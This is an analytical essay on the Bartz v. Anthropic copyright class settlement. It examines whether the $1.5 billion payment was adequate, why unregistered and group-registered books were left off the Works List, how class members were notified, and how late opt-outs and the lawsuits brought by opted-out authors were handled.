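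Alsup replied to this that $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases, and Martínez-Olguín repeated his point. The figure comes from *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act* (2022), a study by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman that class counsel had cited to him. Alsup explained in a footnote that the study covers only cases in which the plaintiffs won awards on the merits and is not limited to class actions. The most common award can also be far below the average, because a few very large awards raise only the average. The average matters more to a class deciding whether to go to trial. Few of the defendants in those earlier cases are likely to have resembled a company that downloaded millions of books.

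Class counsel cited an even lower figure from the preliminary approval hearing, where Alsup remarked that Anthropic could lawfully have bought used books for $1 each and scanned them, so damages might have been "$1 or $5 or $10." That is a fair estimate of what an author lost when Anthropic downloaded a book instead of buying a used copy, but a court cannot award statutory damages below $200 per work, even for innocent infringement. Martínez-Olguín sensibly left the remark out of her order.

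The other comparison was with the proposed Google Books settlement. Google scanned millions of library books without permission in the 2000s, and authors and publishers sued. The two sides agreed to settle, but Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in 2011. Alsup wrote that the Anthropic payment was "an order of magnitude more" than the most that deal would have paid for a book, and Martínez-Olguín quoted him when she assessed the lawyers' results.

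This is weak evidence that $1.5 billion was enough, because a payment can be ten times larger than one in a rejected settlement and still be too small. Alsup noted that the problem with the Google deal was that it released future claims. The Anthropic settlement does not release them. When Story complained that the release was too narrow, Martínez-Olguín answered that a narrow release helps class members because they keep their other claims.

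The later history of the Google case is more relevant, though neither judge mentioned it. The authors kept suing, but Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning was fair use. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed in 2015, and the authors received nothing.

The authors did well compared with plaintiffs in other settlements over statutory damages. The Facebook settlement is a more useful comparison than either of the judge's. Claimants there were to receive at least $345, but only because about 78% of the class did not file claims. The $650 million settlement comes to about $94 for each of an estimated 6.9 million class members. That is 1.9% of the $5,000 maximum, close to the 2.1% of the maximum that Anthropic is paying. But it is only 9% of the $1,000 that Facebook would have owed for a negligent violation, whereas Anthropic is paying more than four times the ordinary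 minimum. Class counsel also cited *Cottle v. Plaid* (2021), in which a judge in the same court approved payments of $10 to $39 where the law allowed $5,000 per violation.

### Is it the largest copyright recovery?

Alsup called the deal "the largest copyright class action settlement in history," and Martínez-Olguín repeated this. Class counsel called it the largest publicly reported copyright recovery of any kind.

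The broader claim appears to be right. The obvious comparisons are two jury verdicts, and both were smaller. In 2010 a jury awarded Oracle $1.3 billion against the software company SAP, and in 2019 another awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox. The trial judge threw out Oracle's award as unsupported by the evidence, and an appeals court threw out the one against Cox in 2024. The words "publicly reported" are important because companies often keep settlements confidential, so nobody can rule out a larger secret one.

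Class counsel's own April draft lists several larger class settlements in other areas of law, including $2.67 billion in an antitrust case against Blue Cross Blue Shield and $1.976 billion for college athletes.

The settlement's record size is also little evidence of whether the class got enough, since the total is so large mainly because Anthropic copied so many books. Donato made a similar point about the Facebook settlement, quoting the Ninth Circuit that a fund's large size next to other recoveries "does not, ipso facto, mean that it is an extraordinary result."

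The jury in the Cox case awarded almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 songs, so the objectors had reason to say a jury might award far more than $3,000 per work. But the appeals court ordered a new trial on damages because it rejected one of the two grounds on which the jury had found Cox liable, not because of the size of the award. A verdict for the authors would have faced the same kind of risk on appeal, in addition to any due process challenge.

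### How good did the authors' chances have to be?

The judge and the objectors disagreed about whether a guaranteed $3,000 was worth more than a chance at a larger sum.

Divided equally among 482,460 works, $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 each, before lawyers' fees and other costs. On average, a trial would have been worth the same as the settlement if the chance of winning, multiplied by the average award per work, also came to $3,109. Dividing $3,109 by the award therefore gives the break-even chance:

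| Average award per work | Total verdict | Chance of winning at which a trial matches the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | about $362 million | None; even a certain win would pay less |
| $15,000 | about $7.2 billion | 20.7% |
| $30,000 | about $14.5 billion | 10.4% |
| $150,000 | about $72.4 billion | 2.1% |

If the jury had awarded the minimum, the class would have won less than a quarter of the settlement amount. But at $15,000 per work, around the middle of the range for ordinary infringement, a trial would have been the better bet if the class had more than about a one-in-five chance of winning. Alsup called its case strong, which suggests its chances were better than that. To justify the settlement, then, its defenders can't rely only on the risk of losing. They also have to believe that the award would have been fairly low, or that the class would have had trouble keeping a high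 one.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly that "winning" has to mean collecting the money. The class needed to stay certified, win at trial and then defend the verdict on appeal, so its overall chance was the product of its chances at each step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these were 80%, 75% and 75%. The overall chance would be 45%, and the expected recovery from a trial would match the settlement if the average award were about $6,900 per work. That is well within the range for ordinary infringement, but it adds up to $3.3 billion, more than double the largest copyright verdict mentioned above.

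Delay also reduces the value of a verdict. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting three extra years for the money would have raised the class's break-even chance for a $15,000 award from 20.7% to about 24%. A trial and appeals would also have added legal costs, and Anthropic might not have been able to pay the largest sums in the table.

The calculation also treats a certain $3,000 as equal to a 10% chance of $30,000. An author with a single book could sensibly prefer the certain money, while a publisher with thousands of titles might be more willing to gamble. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that more bargaining would have produced a better offer, which would favor the objectors. But the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files too, a benefit the table doesn't include.

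The settlement looks reasonable to me only if a verdict of several billion dollars was unlikely to survive. The history of large copyright verdicts and the Ninth Circuit's decision in *ViSalus* both suggest that it was.

### Did the judge have to estimate the odds?

Martínez-Olguín did not estimate the class's chance of winning or the likely jury award, and the Ninth Circuit did not require her to. The objectors in the Facebook case had asked Donato to follow the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, and base his decision on specific percentages. They assumed a 15% chance of winning, which they said made the case worth about $1.88 billion, nearly three times the Facebook settlement.

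Donato refused, quoting *Rodriguez v. West Publishing* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit said it had "never prescribed a particular formula" for testing a settlement that the two sides had negotiated honestly. The Ninth Circuit also said that judging whether a payment is adequate involves "gross approximations and rough justice." Donato thought the 15% figure had no basis. He said that lawyers would be unlikely to spend their own money on a long trial they had an 85% chance of losing, and that percentages in general "create a false sense of analytical rigor."

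He was right that nobody can predict a jury verdict to the nearest percent, but a break-even figure would still have been useful to class members deciding whether to opt out. It shows how pessimistic someone has to be to prefer the settlement, without predicting the verdict.

Donato also gave more detail than Martínez-Olguín did in place of a number. He named four factual disputes that a jury would have had to settle, including whether Facebook's software collected a scan of "face geometry" and whether users had consented. Martínez-Olguín wrote mostly in general terms about novel claims, an uncertain trial and possible appeals. She relied for specifics on Alsup's October opinion, which explained what the authors still had to prove and how Anthropic might have reduced the damages. Her ruling and Alsup's together probably amount to the realistic assessment that the law requires, though most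 of the analysis is in Alsup's.

She was stricter with the objectors. In the part of her order about fees, she wrote that they "do not convincingly explain" why the settlement was insufficient given the risks. This was softer than class counsel's April draft, which said that they "do not explain" it, apart from citing the range of statutory damages. A convincing explanation was still a lot to expect from authors who were mostly writing without lawyers and had never seen the two million pages of evidence. Class counsel had seen the evidence, and even they listed the risks in their motion for final approval without saying how likely any of them was.

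## Why were objections about books left off the list rejected?

Most of the 29 people and companies who objected to the Works List or the class definition wanted payment for books that would otherwise earn them nothing from the settlement, whereas authors who thought $3,000 was too little could still expect to receive it. In her *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Bishop quoted the class notice's figure of about four million different works downloaded by Anthropic, around 2.5 million of them in languages other than English. The 482,460 books on the list are about 12% of that total.

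In her July order, Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected these objections for three reasons: people outside the class have no standing (the legal right to object), owners of unlisted books keep their claims against Anthropic, and the registration and ISBN requirements let the class prove its case for all the listed books together. These reasons address most of the objections, but they leave real doubt about authors who registered several books under one number.

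### Who was left out

Class counsel's motion for final approval named 17 objectors who opposed the registration requirement. Eight were Italian publishers, including Garzanti, Longanesi and Newton Compton. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a book, so an Italian publisher has little reason to register with the US Copyright Office. According to the class notice, most of the 2.5 million non-English works had no US registration.

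Many American authors were left out because their publishers had not registered their books, sometimes even though the contract required it. Writer Beware reproduced a post by a writer whose publisher had registered two books but not three others. The publisher gets half the payment for the two registered books. These authors may have a better complaint against their publishers than against the settlement. Macmillan admitted that the missing registrations were largely its mistake and promised to pay affected authors what they would have received. In April, Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had promised this.

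The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) explained that registering a book now would not bring it into the class. The Guild told authors that a book had to have been registered before the infringement in 2021 or within three months of publication. The settlement's cutoff, August 10, 2022, allows slightly more time.

Some writers were left out because of the form of their work. Tombs and Leahy complained that the ISBN requirement excluded journal articles. A short story can be missing from the list even when its anthology is included. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* explains that a publisher's registration of an anthology usually covers only the selection and arrangement of the pieces, not stories whose authors kept the copyright.

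Other objectors, such as Chase and Grace, believed the list left out books that met every requirement. Martínez-Olguín didn't rule this out. She wrote that claims over missing books survive even if the books "otherwise meet or appear to meet the other class criteria."

Federal employees are a different case because the class definition excludes them regardless of what they wrote. The judge treated their objections as requests to add books to the list and answered that only listed works are in the class. But even a federal employee who wrote a listed novel would be outside the class, so the release should not bind them, although the judge did not say so explicitly.

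### Can someone outside the class object?

Rule 23 gives class members the right to object to a settlement. Martínez-Olguín relied on a 2020 decision from her own court in *In re Cathode Ray Tube*, an antitrust case, where the judge struck objections from people outside the class. Class counsel had explained in their motion that the rule exists because a settlement does not legally harm people whose claims it does not release.

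Bishop had called class counsel's standing argument circular because it used the exclusion of foreign authors as the reason not to hear their objections to that exclusion. She compared the case to a settlement for a company's workers that covered Hondurans but left out Nicaraguans. She wrote that no court would refuse to hear the Nicaraguans on the ground that only Hondurans were in the class.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The Nicaraguan workers could still sue their employer, and if their claims were as strong as the Hondurans', they would have lost only the convenience of suing together. The standing rule makes sense in that situation, but it is harsher on excluded people who can't realistically sue alone, such as many owners of unregistered books. Bishop also pointed out that the excluded foreign authors had received no notice. They could have asked to join the case as parties,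 but only if they had heard about it.

The standing rule also doesn't resolve an objection from an author who owns one listed book and one missing book, because that author is a class member and can object. Martínez-Olguín therefore needed the other two answers she gave.

Judge Martínez-Olguín could not have added books to the list, even if a class member had made a good argument for it. In *Hanlon v. Chrysler*, the Ninth Circuit held that a court must accept or reject a settlement as a whole and cannot rewrite its terms. At most, the judge could have refused approval and left the two sides to negotiate again.

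Those negotiations would have been difficult. Anthropic had agreed to pay another $3,000 for each work above 500,000, so the first 17,540 additions would have cost it nothing but reduced the average payment for everyone else from about $3,109 to $3,000. At the agreed rate, adding 2.5 million non-English works would have cost Anthropic roughly $7.4 billion. Writer Beware, which thought Bishop's objection a long shot, called an expansion on that scale the "exact nightmare" Anthropic had settled to prevent.

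### Why did the class need registered books?

The Copyright Act of 1976 made registration voluntary, but Congress still wanted authors and publishers to register, because a public record helps people find out who owns a work and ask permission to use it. Congress therefore reserved two remedies, statutory damages and reimbursement of lawyers' fees, for owners who register early. Without the deadline, an owner could wait to register until someone infringed the book and still get both remedies. The law allows three months after publication so that new books are protected while the paperwork is under way.

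Bishop argued that requiring foreign authors to register was both unfair and contrary to the statute. She is right that they can sue in the United States without registering, although Congress created that exception in 1988, not in the 1970s as she wrote. But the exception covers only the right to sue, and the separate rule requiring registration for statutory damages applies to foreign and American works alike. In 2009, a federal judge in New York applied that rule to foreign works, other than some live broadcasts, in the Premier League's lawsuit against YouTube.

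This difference in remedies was a good reason to leave unregistered books out of the class. The owner of an unregistered book has to show actual losses or Anthropic's profits from the infringement, and both could vary from book to book. A trial covering millions of such books would have involved a separate small dispute about money for each one.

Registration also made the rest of the case easier to prove. Martínez-Olguín quoted Alsup's class certification order, which used the ISBN or ASIN to match each file to its registration and treated the certificate as presumptive proof of the copyright. In their April draft, class counsel warned that matching books by author or title alone would be "difficult, costly, and prone to error."

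These are strong reasons for the class Alsup certified for trial but weaker ones for limiting a settlement, because the two sides could have agreed to pay less for unregistered books. In the 2000s, freelance writers who had sued over the use of their articles in electronic databases reached a settlement that paid much less for unregistered articles. The Second Circuit rejected it in 2011 because nobody had separately represented the writers who held only those weaker claims. A broader Anthropic settlement was therefore possible, but it would probably have needed separate lawyers for the owners of unregistered books, and those owners would have received much less than $3,000 each.

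### Forty novels under one number

Pinder's complaint was different because she had registered her books, but the Works List counted her group registration of more than 40 novels as one work. Authors Alliance quotes her objection that the settlement paid her "as if Anthropic infringed one book."

Suppose an author registered exactly 40 novels under one number and Anthropic downloaded all of them. Using a payment of $3,100 per work, before fees and costs, the possible results are:

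| How the novels are treated | Total payment | Claims the author keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own registration and is on the list | $124,000 | None |
| One number is on the list and covers all 40 | $3,100, or about $78 per novel | None |
| One number is on the list but covers only one novel | $3,100 | Claims over the other 39 |

The last two rows have very different consequences for the author. If the listed number covers all 40 novels, the author gives up 40 claims for a single payment of $78 per novel, about a tenth of the ordinary $750 minimum. If the number covers only one novel, the author gets the usual payment and can still sue over the other 39. Those claims would be worth $29,250 at the $750 minimum if they succeeded.

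The author could reasonably argue in court that each novel should count separately. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), the Ninth Circuit allowed separate statutory damages for home photographs registered in groups, because each photograph had its own economic value. A novel sold separately seems at least as independent as one photograph in a database.

The July order mentions group registrations in only one sentence. Martínez-Olguín wrote that the release does not affect objections seeking to add works to the list, including those from people "who challenge the treatment of group registrations," because only listed works are in the class. This suggests that an author's other 39 novels are not on the list and that the settlement does not release claims over them.

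Another objector, Houghton, had found more than one "Unique ID" and argued that this made the list unclear. Judge Martínez-Olguín accepted class counsel's explanation that the administrator had created these IDs only to process claims, and that the copyright registration number identifies each work. Houghton had filed two timely claims under different IDs, and class counsel reported that the administrator had withdrawn the duplicate after consulting Houghton.

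That resolves Houghton's problem but makes Pinder's worse. If the registration number identifies the work, Anthropic can argue that listing the number puts every novel registered under it on the list. Class counsel's motion supports this argument, since they wrote that when an ISBN and a registration number point to different books, the registration number determines which work is in the class.

Class counsel answered Pinder directly in their April draft, writing that any author can register books individually and that her objection was late. The registration argument may explain why the list counted her novels as it did, but it was too late for her to register them separately before Anthropic downloaded them. The argument also doesn't settle which claims she gave up. The judge left it out of her order and declined to reject the objection as late.

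A reader who commented on Writer Beware's post about the ruling, and who said they were not a lawyer, noticed how little Judge Martínez-Olguín had written about group registrations. The reader thought that if the judge believed delaying the settlement would do more harm than leaving errors in the list, she should have said so. The criticism is fair. Martínez-Olguín defended the list as a way to avoid "any ambiguity in what claims are or are not released," but the list created an ambiguity for group registrations. One sentence stating whether the release covers every book under a listed number would have removed it. I think the wording about group registrations gives Pinder the better argument, but she may have to sue to find out whether a court agrees.

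### What is a surviving claim worth?

Authors Alliance noted that the judge took care to remind people outside the class that they could still sue. How much this helps depends mainly on whether they registered their books in time:

| Owner | Statutory damages available? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in time, but the list missed the book | Yes | Finding a lawyer and suing separately |
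| Federal employee whose registered book is on the list | Yes | Confirming that the release does not apply |
| Registered several books under one number | Yes, if the claims survived | Anthropic may argue that the release covers every book |
| US owner who never registered | No | Must register before suing, and can probably prove only a small loss |
| Foreign owner who never registered | No | Can sue without registering, but can probably prove only a small loss |

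An owner whose registered book is missing from the list may not be badly off. The owner loses a nearly certain $3,000 but can seek up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, as authors who opted out are doing in their own lawsuits. The court can also order Anthropic to pay a successful owner's legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer. Alsup's decision to limit the class to listed books protects these owners from losing their claims without being paid.

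An owner who never registered is in a much worse position. That owner can seek actual damages, but these may amount to only the price of the one copy Anthropic avoided buying. The owner can also seek Anthropic's profits from the infringement, but would have to connect them to the pirated copy. Alsup held that training was fair use, and Anthropic says its commercial models did not train on these libraries, so there may be little profit to claim. Filing a case in federal court costs about $400, which could easily be more than the owner would win for one book.

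The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office, can award up to $7,500 for a work that its owner registered late. But a company can refuse to take part, which ends the case there. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse, since a few successful claims could encourage thousands more.

Copyright owners may also be too late to sue, because they have only three years to do so. That period ended in June 2024 if counted from the LibGen downloads and in July 2025 if counted from the PiLiMi downloads, both before Martínez-Olguín ruled. But the Ninth Circuit counts the three years from when an owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages even for infringement more than three years old.

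Anthropic could argue that owners should have known by August 2024, when the authors sued, which would give them until August 2027 to file suit. Owners could answer that they could not have known about the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads until Alsup described them in June 2025, which would give them until June 2028. Some may still not know. As far as Writer Beware could tell in April, only the LibGen collection was publicly available, so an author whose book was only in PiLiMi would have had trouble checking.

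A pending class action can also pause the filing deadline for people in the proposed class, under the Supreme Court's decision in *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974). This should help owners of registered books left off the list, because they fit the class definition until Alsup limited it to listed works in the fall of 2025. It probably won't help owners whose books never met the registration requirement. The pause applies only to individual lawsuits under *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), another Supreme Court decision, so excluded owners could not use it to bring a late class action.

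## Were class members told enough, and who could leave late?

A class settlement can end the claims of people who never appear in court, but only after a serious effort to notify them and a chance to leave. Here, the owner of a listed book who did nothing by February 9, 2026 stood to lose any claim over Anthropic's downloads, even if they had never heard of the settlement.

Rule 23 requires the "best notice that is practicable under the circumstances," including individual notice to everyone the parties can identify with reasonable effort. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Supreme Court said the method must be one that someone who really wanted to inform the absent people might choose. Alsup quoted that test in his October opinion and added that a settlement can bind people who never receive the notice.

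Four objectors, Werner, Hampton, Chakanga and Story, argued that the notice was inadequate. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled them all in her July order. She had good evidence that the notice reached enough people. Her answer to the complaint that the notice pushed class members toward filing a claim is weaker, partly because Alsup had made the same complaint.

### How many people did the notice reach?

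JND Legal Administration, the settlement administrator, collected addresses from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon. It sent letters and emails to 594,945 potential class members. Notices to about 89,000 of them came back undeliverable. The remaining 506,194 people and companies were linked to 480,114 works, or 99.5% of the Works List. JND also sent reminders, advertised in publications such as *Publishers Weekly* and *The Atlantic*, and bought online ads that appeared about 100 million times.

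Martínez-Olguín wrote that 99.5% was "within" the 70% to 95% range that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable. It is above that range, so the error doesn't weaken her conclusion. But the guideline applies to the share of class members a notice campaign reaches, and 99.5% is a share of books. A book counted as reached even if only the publisher received a letter and the author's was returned.

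Counting people and companies instead gives 506,194 out of 594,945, or 85%, which is within the range. That figure could be too high, because it leaves out owners JND never identified, and a letter that didn't come back may have gone unread or to an old address. But it also doesn't count people reached only by the ads or the news coverage, which Alsup put at more than 800 articles and broadcasts in about a month. The plan also called for JND to contact a book's other known owners whenever someone claimed the book or opted it out, so an author whose first letter didn't arrive had another chance to hear about the settlement.

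These are good numbers for a class of hundreds of thousands of authors, heirs and companies. The objectors had a better case about what the notice said.

### What did Alsup make class counsel change?

The settlement website was open and class members were filing claims before JND mailed any letters. Alsup spent much of November 2025 correcting what the site showed them.

In his *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master* (2025), dated November 7, Alsup found that class counsel had rewritten parts of the notice and published some of the changes without his approval. One new sentence warned that anyone who missed the claims deadline would have to accept the division of money that others had agreed on. Alsup struck it because it might prompt someone who would rather opt out to file a claim.

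On November 18, in a *Further Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice* (2025), he objected that class counsel had made it "hard to get out but easy to get back in." The settlement agreement required both people leaving the class and people rejoining it to identify their books and their rights in them, but the notice mentioned this requirement only for those leaving.

Two days later, Alsup wrote in the *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (2025) that the whole process steered people away from opting out. Class counsel had promised a way to opt out electronically, but the website had none. People could also reach the claim form through a direct link without seeing the rest of the site, and the form never mentioned opting out. Alsup thought it "probable" that some people would complete it without realizing they could leave. Even before the greeting, the draft email told recipients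 to use their number to file a claim.

He ordered class counsel to disable the claim form immediately and to fix the website by 7:30 a.m. on November 25. Any button or prefilled form for claiming needed an equivalent for opting out. The site also had to explain all four options (claim, opt out, object or do nothing) before linking to any of them. He rewrote the email line by line, replacing an opening that told people they might be "entitled to money" with a neutral title. Class counsel had made the required changes to the site by November 24, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz class counsel revamps class website* (2025).

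Martínez-Olguín relied on this history to reject the complaint about steering. She wrote that the court had reviewed the notice in detail several times and given class counsel "precise directives." Chakanga had already disputed this use of Alsup's orders, arguing in a reply described by Authors Alliance that Alsup had ordered equal treatment of the two options but had never found that class counsel achieved it.

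Chakanga was right about that. In another order of November 20, the *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline* (2025), Alsup told class counsel to make the changes and send out the notice, because he did not want to see it again. Martínez-Olguín later found that the notice satisfied Rule 23, but did not find that it gave the options "equal dignity."

Still, an order to fix a notice is some evidence that the lawyers fixed it, especially when the judge dictated much of the wording. The letters and emails also went out on December 1, after the corrections, so most class members' first direct notice should have been the improved version. Martínez-Olguín could have made this point explicitly, since it answers the objection better than the number of times the court reviewed the text.

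It doesn't help people who had filed claims through the old website. For them, Alsup had class counsel add a statement to the top of the mailed notice that some answers on the website might have changed. The statement did not mention that the website had played down opting out. But these people had more than two months to read the full notice and change their minds.

### Did the notice undersell a lawsuit?

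Hampton and Chakanga argued that the notice offered a "false binary" between taking the settlement money and opting out to "get nothing." According to EIN Presswire, Hampton had 25 books on the list, worth about $75,000 under the settlement. If she sued alone and a jury found willful infringement, she could win up to $3.75 million.

Martínez-Olguín answered that the notice gave the range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 per work. Class members therefore had the number Hampton said mattered. The settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, also says opting out was the only choice that let owners file their own lawsuits over the claims being settled. "Get nothing" is accurate if it means nothing from the settlement, though an author reading quickly might not take it that way.

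Hampton's comparison has the opposite problem. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per book, she would receive $18,750 for her 25 books, a quarter of what the settlement offers, and she would get nothing if she lost. A notice that emphasized $3.75 million would have been at least as misleading as one that emphasized the settlement payment.

The two objectors also argued that an author who saw the damages range in the notice might not have realized that every book on the list already met the registration rules for statutory damages. The class definition includes only such books, and the rules keep many other authors from suing. A sentence in the notice explaining this would have helped people judge what they were giving up.

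### Did the sealed records matter?

Direct notice went out on December 1, 2025. The opt-out deadline was originally January 15, 2026. The court had extended it to January 29 by the time the parties filed their *Case Management Statement* (2026), and later extended it again to February 9. Class members therefore had 70 days to opt out, twice the 35 days that the Northern District's guidelines call for.

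For the first 51 of those days, thousands of pages of evidence and legal argument were under seal. They included summary judgment records, class certification briefs and expert declarations, some of which the objectors believed would help prove willful infringement. The court unsealed them on January 21. Chakanga asked for at least 60 more days to study them and consult a lawyer, but the extension from January 29 to February 9 added only 11.

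Martínez-Olguín ruled that the sealing had not made the notice period unreasonably short. Alsup's rulings on fair use, class certification and preliminary approval were on the court's website, and she thought they gave class members "ample factual basis" to decide.

This is convincing for the basic choice. Readers could learn from those rulings which pirate libraries Anthropic had used, what it did with the files, and why Alsup thought the authors had a strong case. That was enough for an author to decide whether a certain $3,000 was better than a risky lawsuit.

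The rulings were less useful for judging how risky the lawsuit would be. Someone hoping for $150,000 per book needed to know how strong the evidence of willfulness was, and Alsup had not decided that question. Few authors would have read thousands of pages, but a lawyer advising them might have, and 19 days was not long to find a lawyer and get an opinion. But the law requires only enough information for a reasonable choice, not access to the whole case file. People who opted out could also seek the evidence again in their own lawsuits.

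The absence of the fair use ruling from the settlement website is harder to excuse. The judge answered that people could find the ruling on the court's own site, but the notice sent them to the settlement site for information, and class counsel could easily have added a link there.

Chakanga also cited *Avery v. TEKsystems*, a Ninth Circuit decision from January 28, 2026, to argue that a short opt-out period over the holidays, combined with sealed records, was a serious defect. Martínez-Olguín did not mention *Avery* in her answer, so it is hard to tell why she thought this case was different.

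### Who could leave late?

A judge can let a class member opt out after the deadline if the delay resulted from "excusable neglect." Martínez-Olguín took this rule from the Ninth Circuit's 2018 decision on the Volkswagen diesel settlement. The Supreme Court explained the standard in *Pioneer v. Brunswick* (1993), a bankruptcy case. Judges consider the harm to the other side, the length of the delay and its effect on the case, the reason for the delay, and whether the late person acted in good faith.

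The judge had ten late requests before her, counting nine that class counsel reported and one from Donald Passman, the entertainment lawyer. She allowed two and refused eight:

| Class member | Asked to leave | Days late | What the judge relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordi Castells | February 16 | 7 | Said he never received the notice; acted within days of speaking to a lawyer | Allowed |
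| Laura Esquivel | March 30 | 49 | Had a stroke; lives in Mexico and could not understand the English notice | Allowed |
| Donald Passman | June 30 | 141 | JND had mailed him three notices, and he had asked his publisher about the settlement in April | Refused |
| Seven others | After February 9 | Not given | Had not shown excusable neglect | Refused |

Castells had the easiest case for leaving the settlement late. He learned of the lawsuit from his aunt and co-author, Esquivel, spoke to a lawyer on February 12 and sent his request to leave four days later. The week's delay did little harm, since class members could still file claims until March 30.

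Esquivel's delay was longer. She heard about the settlement from a friend on February 10, the day after the deadline, and spoke to the lawyer at the same time as her nephew. She did not submit her opt-out request until March 30 because she had suffered a stroke. If she had been healthy, she could have signed the short form that week. Her lawyer could not sign it for her because Alsup had required every class member to sign personally, even though the settlement agreement would have let a representative do it.

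JND mailed Passman a full notice on December 1, a reminder in March and another notice in late April. None came back, and the address matched the one on his California State Bar profile. He wrote to his publisher about the settlement on April 17, and a stamp on the April notice showed that he had received it by May 13. He waited until June 30, almost seven weeks after the final hearing, to ask to leave the settlement. Martínez-Olguín wrote that letting him leave then would undermine the settlement's finality.

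Esquivel took 48 days to act after learning of the settlement, and Passman took 48 days after the date on that stamp, so the length of their delays doesn't explain the different results. Esquivel had a medical reason, had missed the deadline before she knew it existed, and asked to leave while the claims period was still open. Passman had a letter in December, legal training and no comparable obstacle. The judge's distinction between them seems sound.

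Her treatment of the other seven is harder to assess because she dealt with them in one sentence, without naming them or describing their reasons. That was enough if they gave no reasons.

Class counsel had wanted Martínez-Olguín to refuse Esquivel and Castells too, at least temporarily, because they had not shown that the other owners of their six works agreed. Esquivel replied that the notice set no such condition. According to the notice, one owner's decision to opt out would remove a book for all its owners. Martínez-Olguín did not mention the consent argument in her ruling.

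Class counsel invented a requirement, but they had a legitimate concern. A publisher that had already filed a claim for one of Esquivel's novels would lose its payment because of her late request. A timely opt-out could have the same effect, although the publisher would have known sooner.

Esquivel said that the notice had no Spanish version, and the judge accepted her inability to read it as part of her excuse, but he also found that the notice campaign was the best practicable. The two findings are compatible if few owners of US-registered books read only Spanish, which is likely. But an owner in Esquivel's position who had no friend to mention the settlement would have remained in the class without understanding the letter, and JND would presumably have counted that owner as reached.

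Martínez-Olguín's ruling does not describe Anthropic's arguments against the late opt-outs. The company had a clear interest in opposing them, because it owes the full $1.5 billion either way, so a late opt-out saves it no money and exposes it to another lawsuit. Esquivel, for example, joined about 100 others in suing the company on June 17, while the judge was still considering her request.

### What has happened to the people who opted out?

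The first lawsuit by people who had opted out came in December 2025 from six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou. The company ClaimsHero had recruited clients for such cases by advertising the $150,000 maximum. Writer Beware reported that ClaimsHero failed to make clear that signing up authorized it to opt them out of the settlement. Alsup called its advertising a "bait-and-switch" and ordered it to tell prospective clients that they could end up with nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams ‘Hold-Up Artist’ in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025). In the same month, he made class counsel present opting out more fairly. He seems to have wanted authors to know both that they could leave and what they might lose by leaving.

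Carreyrou and the others originally sued several AI companies together, but in June 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts of the Northern District of California split up the case. According to Levy's *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit* (2026), Pitts did not think the companies' alleged use of the same pirated library was enough to justify suing them together. The part against Anthropic, now called *Cambronne v. Anthropic*, continues alongside related cases. The two sides have agreed to try private mediation by June 14, 2027, according to *Joint filing* (2026), an update from PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies.

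Daniel Gilbert, another author who opted out, is suing without a lawyer and wants to keep his publisher, Wiley, from sharing anything he wins. Gilbert says he asked Wiley whether it would pursue Anthropic and received no answer within the 30 days he gave it. Under his contract, an author who sues alone after the publisher declines keeps the whole recovery. Wiley later filed a claim in the settlement, but Gilbert's opt-out had already removed the book. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge sets a schedule in an opt-out author's solo suit* (2026) reported that motions that could decide his case without a trial are due by November 26, 2027.

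The largest of these lawsuits is *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, which Esquivel joined. The plaintiffs include the author Thomas William Shakespeare and Atari co-founder Nolan Bushnell. Their *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* (2026) names Anthropic and two of its co-founders, Ben Mann and chief executive Dario Amodei, as defendants. Like the Carreyrou group, the plaintiffs brought individual claims in a joint lawsuit instead of a class action, and each wants a separate jury trial. They seek up to $150,000 per work, according to MLex's *Anthropic, co-founders face new US copyright infringement suit from 100 authors* (2026).

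They have added a claim that was not part of *Bartz*. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system Anthropic used, normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. The plaintiffs argue that Anthropic therefore distributed their books as well as copying them. The added claim wouldn't get them a second award of statutory damages for the same book, but it would give them another way to prove Anthropic is liable.

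Anthropic has asked Pitts to dismiss the case. Its arguments, which PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) summarizes, show how much a person can still have to prove after opting out:

- **The settlement.** Eight of the works are on the Works List but not on the court-approved list of opt-outs, so Anthropic says their owners must seek any relief from the *Bartz* court. Some plaintiffs had been asking to opt out late, which may explain the mismatch.
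- **Ownership.** Anthropic says that 67 works are registered to someone else. Three plaintiffs have withdrawn part of their claims for this reason.
- **Time.** Anthropic says the plaintiffs sued too late and that one sentence in the complaint about when they discovered the infringement is not enough to save claims over 875 works.
- **Uploading.** Anthropic says the plaintiffs describe what BitTorrent can do, without identifying any book that it sent to anyone.

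The argument over the time limit could affect the most works. If the three-year limit ran from the downloads, it expired for the LibGen books two months before Bartz sued, so the class action came too late to pause it. The original authors' LibGen claims would have been late too. For those books, the plaintiffs therefore need the Ninth Circuit's discovery rule. For the PiLiMi books, about 11 months remained when Bartz sued, so a pause could save those claims. Anthropic argues that any pause does not cover the distribution claim or the claim over its central library, because the *Bartz* complaint did not assert them.

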